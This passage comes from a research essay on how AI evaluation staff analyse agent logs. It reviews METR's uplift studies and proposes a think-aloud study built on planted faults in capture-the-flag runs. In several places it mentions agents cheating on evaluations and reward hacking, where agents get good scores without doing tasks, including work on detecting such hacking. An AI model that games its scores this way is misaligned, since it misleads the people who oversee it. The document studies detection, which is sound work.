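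METR learned about the withheld tasks by asking participants. Their self-reports revealed a gap in the trial's data, which included only submitted tasks. Participants could report withholding a task because that was a deliberate decision, whereas nobody had ever observed the overall effect of AI.

Meanwhile, the self-reports that had held up in the first trial were becoming unreliable. Developers now used agents that worked on their own, and many did something unrelated in the meantime. Some told METR that they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Timing a task is much harder when someone keeps returning to it between other jobs.

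Researchers who study evaluators could face the same refusals. If they banned agents to keep the sessions simple, they would recruit people willing to read logs unaided, who may read them differently from their colleagues.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose). METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast.

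METR compared results on the same task, so nobody had to imagine working with a different tool. The pilot shows that researchers can have people spend the equivalent of a full working day on one fixed task, far longer than the tasks in the experiments on thinking aloud. But it doesn't measure how much AI helps compared with working without it, and a speed-up doesn't explain why someone tried one way of shortening the script and abandoned another.

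### People who know that self-reports are unreliable

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had affected their work. The wording of the questions made a large difference to the answers. When METR asked how much faster AI made their tasks, the median answer was 3 times. When it asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times.

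The two can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise bother with, such as an interactive dashboard that would have taken days to build by hand but matters little to the project. However, METR intended two of the questions about value to be roughly equivalent, and people still answered them differently.

Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier, in March 2025, when developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI. The survey and the trial covered mostly different people and measured different quantities, so the results don't contradict each other, but the estimate depends even more on memory than the exit survey did. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the answers may also be unrepresentative.

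METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR offers four possible explanations. Its staff know about the gap in the first trial, so they may have corrected their estimates towards the truth, or overcorrected. They may also do different kinds of work, or be less able to switch to tasks where AI adds a lot of value. METR leans slightly towards the first explanation, but the survey can't distinguish between the four.

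Evaluators' job is to know how assessments go wrong, and that knowledge can affect what they tell interviewers. An evaluator who has read about overconfidence may report less confidence in a score than they felt, and one who has read about sandbox faults may remember suspecting the sandbox when they did not. Knowing about a bias can make a report more accurate or just more cautious, and an interviewer can't tell which from the report alone.

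Companies have also used such reports to argue that a model is safe. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which cited a staff survey to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its size and framing and partly because METR had found it hard to get calibrated answers to similar questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but because of other evidence.

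A stronger approach is to collect self-reports and records together. METR later spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees and looked at staff surveys alongside data on staffing, computing power and model performance. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders can therefore do little to check how well the employees' accounts matched the records.

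### Seven METR staff and their coding agents

METR also analysed 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful work without AI. METR divided this by an estimate of how long the person had spent, and got time-savings factors of 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

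METR has good reason to treat these figures as a rough upper limit. To estimate how long someone had worked, it counted the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. If someone read the agent's output for half an hour without typing, some of that time would not be counted, and evaluators do a lot of reading. Dominguez (2026) reports in *The Agent Workforce Kit* that a study at Anthropic found agents spend 80% of an interactive session idle, waiting for a person to answer. The agent's log doesn't show whether the person is reading, thinking or at lunch during that time.

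The language model also had to classify which work had succeeded. It was instructed to treat a change of topic without a complaint as a sign of success, and it tended to count work as successful even when someone had quit the session without comment. But people also change the subject when they give up or plan to check later, so their silence is poor evidence that they approved of the work, as it was with the students who submitted reports unedited.

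METR checked the model's estimates against 34 human estimates and found that the two usually differed by no more than a factor of two or three. It also asked several staff members, at the end of a working day or the next morning, how many times faster Claude Code had made that day's work. All of their answers were lower than the estimate from the logs.

In the first trial, people overestimated the benefit of AI compared with the measurement. Here the staff gave lower figures than the log-based estimate, but that doesn't mean they underestimated the benefit, because the log-based figures are probably too high and the staff knew about the earlier result. The log records what the person typed and what the agent did. To estimate the time saved, a person or a model still has to guess how long the work would have taken without AI.

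These logs come from people at an evaluation organisation, which makes them unusually relevant. But the examples METR describes are mostly ordinary software work, such as adding features and fixing bugs, and METR left out transcripts containing confidential information. The analysis doesn't show how METR's staff decide whether to believe a score.

### Instructions to an agent as evidence of thinking

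Engineers who delegate work to an agent have to tell it what they want as they work, so researchers get a dated record of their intentions without asking for one. Collecting this record afterwards doesn't change how the engineers work, unless they know that someone will read it.

Records of finished work contain much less of this. Epoch AI, a research organisation, adapted METR's method to code contributors added to OpenAI's public Codex repository, without using any agent transcripts. It estimated the effort behind each change, although the highest of three models' estimates was typically 2.5 times the lowest. The descriptions and notes that accompany such changes explain them to reviewers, and need not mention what the engineer first asked for or which of the agent's attempts the engineer discarded.

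Messages to an AI can also show who had an idea. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When exploring research directions, the scientists often asked the AI to propose something to investigate. When developing a specific question, they typically supplied it themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. When carrying out research, they followed up on the AI's output after about a third of requests. They could have checked the rest elsewhere, so the lack of a follow-up doesn't mean they accepted the output unchecked.

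Instructions to an agent are still a poor substitute for a verbal protocol, because people write them for the agent to read. In Ericsson and Simon's terms, writing them is much closer to explaining than to thinking aloud. People tidy them up, leave out what the agent can find for itself, and add details that they know but the agent doesn't.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the evaluator whose agent scored zero asks a second agent for help. If they write, "Check whether any of the ten attempts reached the second machine," that is good evidence that they suspected the network before they saw the answer. An instruction like "Read these ten attempts and tell me why they failed" is harder to interpret, because they may have no theory yet, or they may suspect the network and not mention it to avoid leading the agent. A careful evaluator has good reason to withhold a suspicion, so the instruction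 may reveal least when the evaluator has thought most carefully.

An agent, rather than the evaluator, may also have written some of the words. In the example workflow that METR gave its language model, the agent drafts a plan, and the user corrects and approves it. The corrections are good evidence of what the user thinks, but the approved text is mostly the agent's. Some of METR's staff also had agents start new agent sessions, and the opening messages of these sessions can be mistaken for ones a person typed. METR checked 100 messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes of this kind.

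Standing instructions make individual messages less informative. The trial participant who couldn't remember using agents mentions that people can store instructions for reuse, and that Cursor now tries to learn rules about a user's preferences. An evaluator who used to write "always check the sandbox first" in every request might now keep that line in a settings file, so it no longer appears in the messages even though the evaluator still relies on it. Researchers would need to collect the file too, and find out who wrote it.

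People can also delegate a large amount of work while typing very little. In one METR session, a staff member typed two messages to have an agent compare 23 software tools against a written specification. The language model estimated that this would have taken a person 785 minutes. The specification may describe in detail what the staff member wanted, but a reader can't learn much from the messages about how the staff member judged the result.

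The same staff member, the heaviest user of the seven, often had more than ten terminal windows open to monitor several agents at once. When any main agents were running, there were at least 2.3 on average. He wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the work, then sometimes left agents alone for one to three hours or more while he started others. The plans could be valuable to a researcher because they record in advance what he would count as success.

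His attention would be much harder to follow. Each time he returned to an agent, he presumably had to reread or remember its progress. METR's ten-minute periods are too coarse to show these switches. They can show that he wrote to three agents between 10:00 and 10:10, but not that a result from the first changed what he told the third.

Thinking aloud could reveal such a connection, for example if he said "same error as the other one" while typing. But a remark like "no, that's wrong" could refer to any of several agents, including one whose window he had just closed. The researcher would need a screen recording to tell which one he meant, and might still have to ask him. The pooled experiments on reactivity can't show what talking does to someone supervising several agents. In the code-breaking experiment, talking made participants slightly slower to handle interruptions. That delay could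 matter more here, because an engineer with ten terminals open is interrupted all day.

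## A study design for evaluators working in Inspect

Thinking aloud is awkward for someone supervising several agents for hours but practical for someone studying one puzzling log for twenty minutes, so a study of a long evaluation can use different methods for different parts of the work. The design proposed below is for a three-day evaluation in Inspect. Nobody has tried it, and several of its numbers are guesses that a pilot would have to correct.

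Eighteen evaluators each spend three days analyzing the same saved results from an agent that attempted 40 capture-the-flag tasks ten times each. They report what the agent can do and how far to trust its scores. They may rerun a few tasks, and they can use Inspect Scout and their usual AI agents, because a ban on agents would deter many of the people worth studying. Twelve of them think aloud during two short parts of the work and comment on replays at the end of each day. The other six, the silent group, do neither. Paying all 18 for three eight-hour days would cost about $65,000 at $150 an hour, the rate METR paid developers in its first trial.

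### Seven steps over three days

To decide what to record, researchers need a description of the evaluators' work. The most useful one is the guide to log analysis by Dubois and colleagues, which combines practices from the UK AI Security Institute, METR and several other organisations. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it contributed lessons to the guide from its own research, which includes finding agents that cheated on its evaluations. The table spreads the guide's seven steps over the three days. "Logs" here means the harness's own logs, a screen recording, a click log that the researchers add to the viewer, and the evaluator's messages to AI agents.

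| Step | What the evaluator does | Day | Main record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Studies the setup and writes down the question | 1 | The written question |
| 2. Prepare the logs | Removes incomplete runs and builds a searchable database | 1 | Logs alone |
| 3. Explore the logs | Reads agent transcripts, including ten failures on one task | 1 | Concurrent talk for the ten failures, cued report for the rest |
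| 4. Refine the question | Chooses which signs of a fault or refusal to look for | 2 | Cued report |
| 5. Develop a scanner | Builds an automatic search for those signs | 2 | Logs alone |
| 6. Validate the scanner | Compares its results with human labels | 3 | Concurrent talk for ten disagreements |
| 7. Use the results | Decides which scores to trust and writes the report | 3 | The report, then a cued report and an interview |

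The ten failures are the ones behind the zero score in the earlier example. Every evaluator opens them at the same point on the first day and has 20 minutes to decide whether the agent or the sandbox caused them. Thinking aloud while working suits this episode because it is short and because evaluators asked about it later would probably have forgotten their early wrong guesses.

The second episode, also 20 minutes, comes when the evaluator has to decide whether to believe a scanner. This is often hard because scanners vary widely in accuracy. Dubois and colleagues built a refusal scanner with an F1 score of 0.998, where 1 means that it found every case and raised no false alarms. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of only 0.27 and 0.14 for two scanners that look for broken tools. Some of the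 false alarms in that study arose because the scanners lacked information about the benchmark. For example, one benchmark leaves out software packages on purpose, because installing them is part of the task. An evaluator who disagrees with a scanner has to work out whether the scanner's result or their own judgment rests on a mistake about the task.

Evaluators don't talk while they read charts of results, since Ali and Peebles found that talking made people worse at reading graphs. They also write code and reports in silence, because their drafts and instructions to AI agents already record much of what they intended.

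The guide is advice about how to work, and evaluators may work differently. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that much of what they know comes from informal experiments and anecdotes. *The Think Aloud Method* distinguishes three ways people can depart from a researcher's model of a task: they add steps, skip steps, or do them in a different order. Researchers should count all three rather than force everything an evaluator says into the guide's seven steps. For example, it would be useful to know how often evaluators depart from the guide by building a scanner before they have read any agent transcripts.

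The click log can also show whether evaluators choose the transcripts the guide recommends. These include runs that nearly hit their limits, successes in suspiciously few steps, and failures on easy tasks by a model that solved harder ones.

### What the researcher says

Before the first episode, evaluators practise thinking aloud on a sound log from another evaluation. *The Think Aloud Method* suggests a practice task similar to the real one, and reports that most people talk fairly automatically after anything from a few minutes to a quarter of an hour. If someone starts to analyse their own reasoning, the moderator corrects them now, because a correction during the real task would interrupt it. The moderator then reads out this instruction:

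> Please work on this as you would at your own desk, and try to say whatever goes through your mind. You don't need to plan your words or explain anything. Carry on as if you were alone. If you go quiet for a while, a message will ask you to keep talking.

The proposed instruction stays close to the wording of existing scripts. *Prospects and Pitfalls in Combining Eye-Tracking Data and Verbal Reports* (Helle, 2017) reproduces Ericsson and Simon's version, which asks people to say aloud what they are silently saying to themselves. That would leave out patterns an evaluator sees but hasn't put into words, so the proposed instruction asks evaluators to say whatever goes through their minds. The website-testing script in *think aloud design kit* likewise tells people not to plan or explain what they say. The instruction is short because people who hear a long one tend to form their own ideas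 about what the researcher wants.

After 30 seconds of silence, "Keep talking" appears on the screen. Wurgaft and colleagues used automatic reminders every 20 seconds when people weren't speaking enough. A longer wait seems safer because people may go quiet just before they solve an insight problem. The software records the time of each reminder so coders can see whether it came just before a change of mind.

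The moderator listens from another room. If the evaluator asks a question about the task, the moderator may answer only, "Please do what you would do if I weren't here." The moderator may also speak to fix the recording or to stop the session.

At the end of each day, after the evaluators have saved their notes and verdicts, the 12 who talk watch six two-minute clips of their own screen. Three clips show moments when they changed a score, a note or a setting. The computer picks the other three at random, so the selection reveals less about what interests the researchers. With discussion, this should take about half an hour.

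*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing manipulation by chatbots, uses a similar procedure. The moderator stayed silent while the participant talked with a chatbot, noted moments to return to, and then went through the conversation with the participant. The moderator asked "What did you think when this appeared?" and also asked what participants had been looking for when they opened something. The second question assumes they were looking for something. In the proposed study, the moderator asks only "What were you thinking here?" and accepts "I don't remember" as an answer.

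Helle describes an experiment on finding faults in electric circuits in which people reported more with a replay than from memory alone. But she also cites Ericsson's estimate that people can recall their thoughts quite accurately only for tasks lasting five to ten seconds. After several hours, a cued report is best treated as a lead to check against the logs.

The moderator waits until the evaluator has submitted the final report on the third day before asking for reasons, because asking "why" on the first afternoon could change how the person works for the next two days. The moderator then uses the critical decision method to go back over two or three verdicts.

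The researchers analyse these interviews separately from the concurrent talk. *DiLLS* (2026) also had people think aloud while they diagnosed failures in multi-agent systems, but it used the talk to refine the interview questions and based its qualitative analysis on the interviews. That may be enough for judging a tool, but in this study it would replace what evaluators said while reading the log with their interview answers about it.

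### Faults with a known answer

Researchers plant faults in eight of the 40 tasks, two of each kind in the table. If nobody knew whether a zero was genuine, they could describe how an evaluator reached a verdict but couldn't tell whether the verdict was right. They change the setup before running the agent, so that the agent reacts to the fault as it would to a real one.

| Fault | How researchers plant it | What an evaluator could find |
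|---|---|---|
| No route to the second machine | Turn off the sandbox's network access | The same connection error in all ten attempts, and the setting |
| Dead tool | Make the tool return a server error | Repeated errors in the tool's output |
| Unstated answer format | Delete the required format from the prompt | Correct flags that the scorer marked wrong |
| Leaked answer | Leave a solution file in the sandbox | A success in very few steps, and the file |

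The first three faults can make the agent look less able than it is, and the fourth can make it look more able. Mohl and colleagues used similar methods to make test material for their scanners, because ordinary runs contained few clear faults. They made tools return errors or time out, removed tools the prompt called for, deleted details of the answer format, and gave agents the correct solution.

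A planted fault may not be visible. Mohl and colleagues reviewed 15 prompts that a language model had rewritten to be ambiguous, and judged only 13 clearly ambiguous. Agents that had the correct solution often ignored it and tried the task honestly, sometimes failing. An evaluator who read such a run would find no sign that the solution had leaked. Before the study, two experienced evaluators who aren't taking part should check that each fault is realistic and that the available evidence reveals it.

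That evidence has to include more than the agent transcripts. *BenchShield* (2026) tested whether a language model could spot reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task properly, from the task description, agent transcript and result of each of 40 runs. The model was right only 36% of the time, worse than guessing. It missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the runs without hacks. People given only these materials may do better, but they would lack the same information. The transcript shows what the agent tried, while the scorer's code shows which tricks would work and the configuration shows whether the environment allowed them. Participants therefore get all of these files.

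For each task, the evaluator records whether the score is sound, names the suspected cause of any fault, and rates the task for faults on the four-point scale that Mohl and colleagues used. The four levels are no evidence of a fault, a possible fault, a clear fault, and a clear fault that changed the result. The scale distinguishes an evaluator who never noticed a broken tool from one who noticed it but thought it didn't change the result.

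The other 32 tasks are there to catch false alarms, since an evaluator who distrusted every score would find all eight faults. But some of the 32 may have faults that nobody planted. Mohl and colleagues found weaknesses in widely used benchmarks that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported before, and warn that their human graders may have missed some. The researchers should investigate every unexpected report before counting it as a false alarm.

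The consent form tells evaluators that the researchers prepared the material and will explain some details afterwards. It doesn't mention planted faults, because the experiments by Schooler and colleagues suggest that such a warning could make talking more disruptive.

### How many evaluators

If 10% of evaluators have a particular difficulty, such as overlooking the network setting, the chance that a study of n people includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 0.1)ⁿ.

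| Evaluators | Chance of including at least one |
|---|---|
| 4 | 34% |
| 9 | 61% |
| 11 | 69% |
| 12 | 72% |
| 29 | 95% |

The first three sizes match published studies: Park and colleagues had four practitioners, the EvalGen study had nine, and the fairness toolkit study had 11. The formula assumes that everyone with the difficulty shows it during the session. If only half of them do, the chance of seeing it among 12 people falls from 72% to 46%. The formula also assumes that participants are independent, but colleagues who trained together may not be. Even if none of the 12 has the difficulty, it could affect up to about 22% of evaluators, at the 95% confidence level.

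Mohl and colleagues used the same reasoning to work out how many agent transcripts to check. If readers catch 80% of faults and find none in about 75 transcripts, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of transcripts contain a fault. One evaluator could read all 75, but the study would still have data on only one evaluator.

Measuring the effect of talking takes far more people. Suppose that silent evaluators find 50% of planted faults and talking evaluators find 65%, and that each person judges one faulty log. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% two-sided test, the number needed in each group is roughly

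(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.15² ≈ 167

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. A slightly more accurate formula gives 170, or 340 evaluators in total. That is probably more than any study could recruit, since Deng and colleagues found it hard to recruit 11 experienced red-teamers.

A repeated-measures design, in which each person works both silently and while talking, needs far fewer people. In a separate half-day session, all 18 evaluators spend up to ten minutes on each of 16 short logs. They read eight silently and eight while talking, and four logs in each set of eight contain a fault. The study needs roughly 170 × (1 − r) / k people, where k is the number of faulty logs each person reads in each condition and r measures how similar one person's results are across logs. r is 0 if finding one fault doesn't predict finding the next, and 1 if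 each person finds either all the faults or none. With k = 4 and r = 0.2, the study needs 34 people.

| Design | Faulty logs per person | Evaluators needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, one log each | 1 | 340 |
| Two groups, several logs each | 8 | About 100 |
| Everyone works both ways | 8 | 34 |
| Everyone works both ways, but talking affects people differently | 8 | 48 |

This design needs fewer people because each person supplies more judgments and is compared with themselves, so differences in skill between evaluators no longer add noise to the result. But nobody seems to have measured r for evaluators, so 0.2 is a guess. The figure of 34 also depends on talking affecting everyone equally. If its effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which seems quite possible, the study needs 48 people.

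Having each evaluator work both aloud and in silence also assumes that thinking aloud on one log doesn't affect how they read the next. If it makes them more careful and they stay careful afterwards, the comparison will understate its effect. Half of the evaluators should therefore start in silence. Each log should also appear equally often in both conditions, since some faults may be easier to find than others.

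With 18 people, even on the optimistic assumptions, the session could reliably detect a rise from 50% only if it reached a little over 70%. The comparison over the full three days is weaker still. With 12 people talking and six silent, a difference in a measure such as the number of transcripts opened would have to be about 1.5 standard deviations to show up reliably. Comparing the groups could show that talking had badly distorted the work, but even if they looked alike, talking might still have distorted it moderately.

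Some of the short logs could come from an existing collection. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) describes 517 agent transcripts, 249 of them free of cheating, averaging about 26 messages each. Three software engineers checked the original samples and rejected about a fifth of them. But these are synthetic coding sessions in which any fault is cheating by the agent, so researchers would have to create their own logs containing sandbox faults.

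### Turning speech into data

The two episodes and three replays would produce about 26 hours of recordings from the 12 evaluators. The half-day session adds no coding, because only its verdicts matter. *The Think Aloud Method* (1994) estimates that transcribing a recording takes about ten times its length, which would be 260 hours here. Software now does most of the transcription. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), Microsoft Teams transcribed the sessions and two coders corrected the text while watching the video. For work on confidential models, an open-weights transcription model run on the researchers' own computers would be safer.

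Wurgaft and colleagues automated the next step too. They had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing. A language model turned each person's speech into a graph of the steps they had considered. If someone with 1, 2, 4 and 6 said "six times four is 24, and two minus one is one", the graph would go from {1, 2, 4, 6} to {1, 2, 24} and then to {1, 24}, with one multiplication left.

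Two of the researchers also coded 50 attempts by hand. The models agreed with them less than they agreed with each other, although the ranges overlapped considerably. Coding the 50 attempts by hand took just over eight hours on average, so coding all 4,947 would have taken about 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them all in under two hours for $74.

The study was large enough to check for reactivity. Another 60 people played without being asked to talk. They solved 53% of the problems, compared with 49% for people who thought aloud on the same problems, a difference that could be due to chance. Thinking aloud made people about 6% slower, but both groups found mostly the same problems hard.

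Automatic coding would be harder with evaluators than with people playing the Game of 24. Software can check whether a step in the game is possible, but not whether "that looks wrong" refers to the agent or the scorer. Even in the game, some remarks fitted no category, such as a player's general feeling that the solution must involve multiplication. Some results also depended on which model did the coding. In Claude's coding, people who worked backwards from one subgoal solved more problems than people who set none. Patterns like this were weaker or not statistically significant with two other models, which made more errors. Despite the reminders, about a fifth of the recordings contained nothing relevant to the task.

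People can code 26 hours of speech by hand. The researchers write the categories before the main study and test them on pilot recordings. A few invented remarks about the zero score show how the categories might work.

| Remark | Code |
|---|---|
| "Timed out. Timed out again." | Notices evidence |
| "Maybe it can't do networking." | Suggests a cause: the agent |
| "Or there's no route at all." | Suggests a cause: the sandbox |
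| "Where's the compose file?" | Starts a check |
| "Okay, that zero's no good." | Gives a verdict |

Codes also cover long silences, reading aloud, and remarks that fit nowhere else. *The Think Aloud Method* recommends using coders who have no stake in the result and shuffling the protocols so that an impression of one person doesn't influence the coding. The coders for this study would need to understand evaluations but shouldn't know which faults the researchers planted.

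Two people code all the concurrent talk independently, and the researchers measure how well they agree. Simple percentages can mislead. Suppose that the coders decide whether each of 200 remarks suggests a cause. Each says yes to 40 remarks, but they agree on only 28 of them. They also agree that 148 remarks don't suggest a cause, so their overall agreement is 176 out of 200, or 88%. But two people who each said yes to 20% of the remarks at random would agree 68% of the time, since 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

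(0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.63

*The Think Aloud Method* accepts values above 0.70, so these coders would have to improve their definitions even though they agreed on 88% of the remarks.

A language model running locally could serve as a third coder. *Why This and Not That?* (2026) used four open-weights models to code people's interpretations of an AI agent's observations. The best reached a kappa of only 0.50 with the human coder on 199 examples and nine categories. Newer models would probably do better, but researchers would have to test them on recordings from this study. They could use the model to find remarks that both human coders had missed, and let the human coders decide the final codes.

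### Secrets, hazards and managers

To protect unreleased models, the proposed study uses saved runs from a public one. Evaluators may still reveal secrets during a session. Someone who reads a strange refusal might say that last month's unreleased model did the same, or a colleague's message might appear on the screen. Evaluators should therefore be able to review their own recording after each session and delete passages before anyone else sees or hears them. This would slightly weaken the evidence, because someone could also delete an embarrassing mistake. The researchers should publish how many minutes were deleted.

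A company might allow a study of evaluators working on its unreleased models if the recordings stayed on its computers. The researchers and the company would have to agree beforehand on what the company could remove from the published results. It could reasonably remove a model's name or a system prompt. If it could also remove examples of missed faults because they were embarrassing, readers would learn little from the rest.

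Hazardous content needs similar care because an evaluator who thinks aloud about an attack may make it clearer than it is in the agent transcript, and the written protocol makes the explanation searchable. The proposed study uses security puzzles with published solutions and excludes biology and chemistry. Evaluators can pause the recording at any time without giving a reason. The researchers store the speech as securely as the agent transcripts and delete the audio once they finish coding it.

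Anonymity is hard to promise because there are so few evaluators. A colleague could recognise someone from a turn of phrase, or from a comment about a tool that only one team uses. The researchers should get each participant's approval before publishing a quotation, and they shouldn't list the participant's employer next to it.

The scores may be the most sensitive material, because planted faults make the study a test of each evaluator's work. *The Think Aloud Method* warns that acknowledged experts won't want to risk their boss learning that they failed to solve a problem, and that they may avoid lines of reasoning they aren't sure of. The researchers may want to hear exactly that uncertain reasoning.

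Evaluators who expect their manager to listen will probably say what a careful evaluator is supposed to say, so the researchers recruit them directly rather than through their managers. Employers agree in writing that they won't receive recordings, individual results or a list of who took part. If an employer insists on seeing how its own staff performed, the researchers should recruit elsewhere. The consent form names everyone who will hear the audio, and evaluators can withdraw their data until the researchers combine the results.
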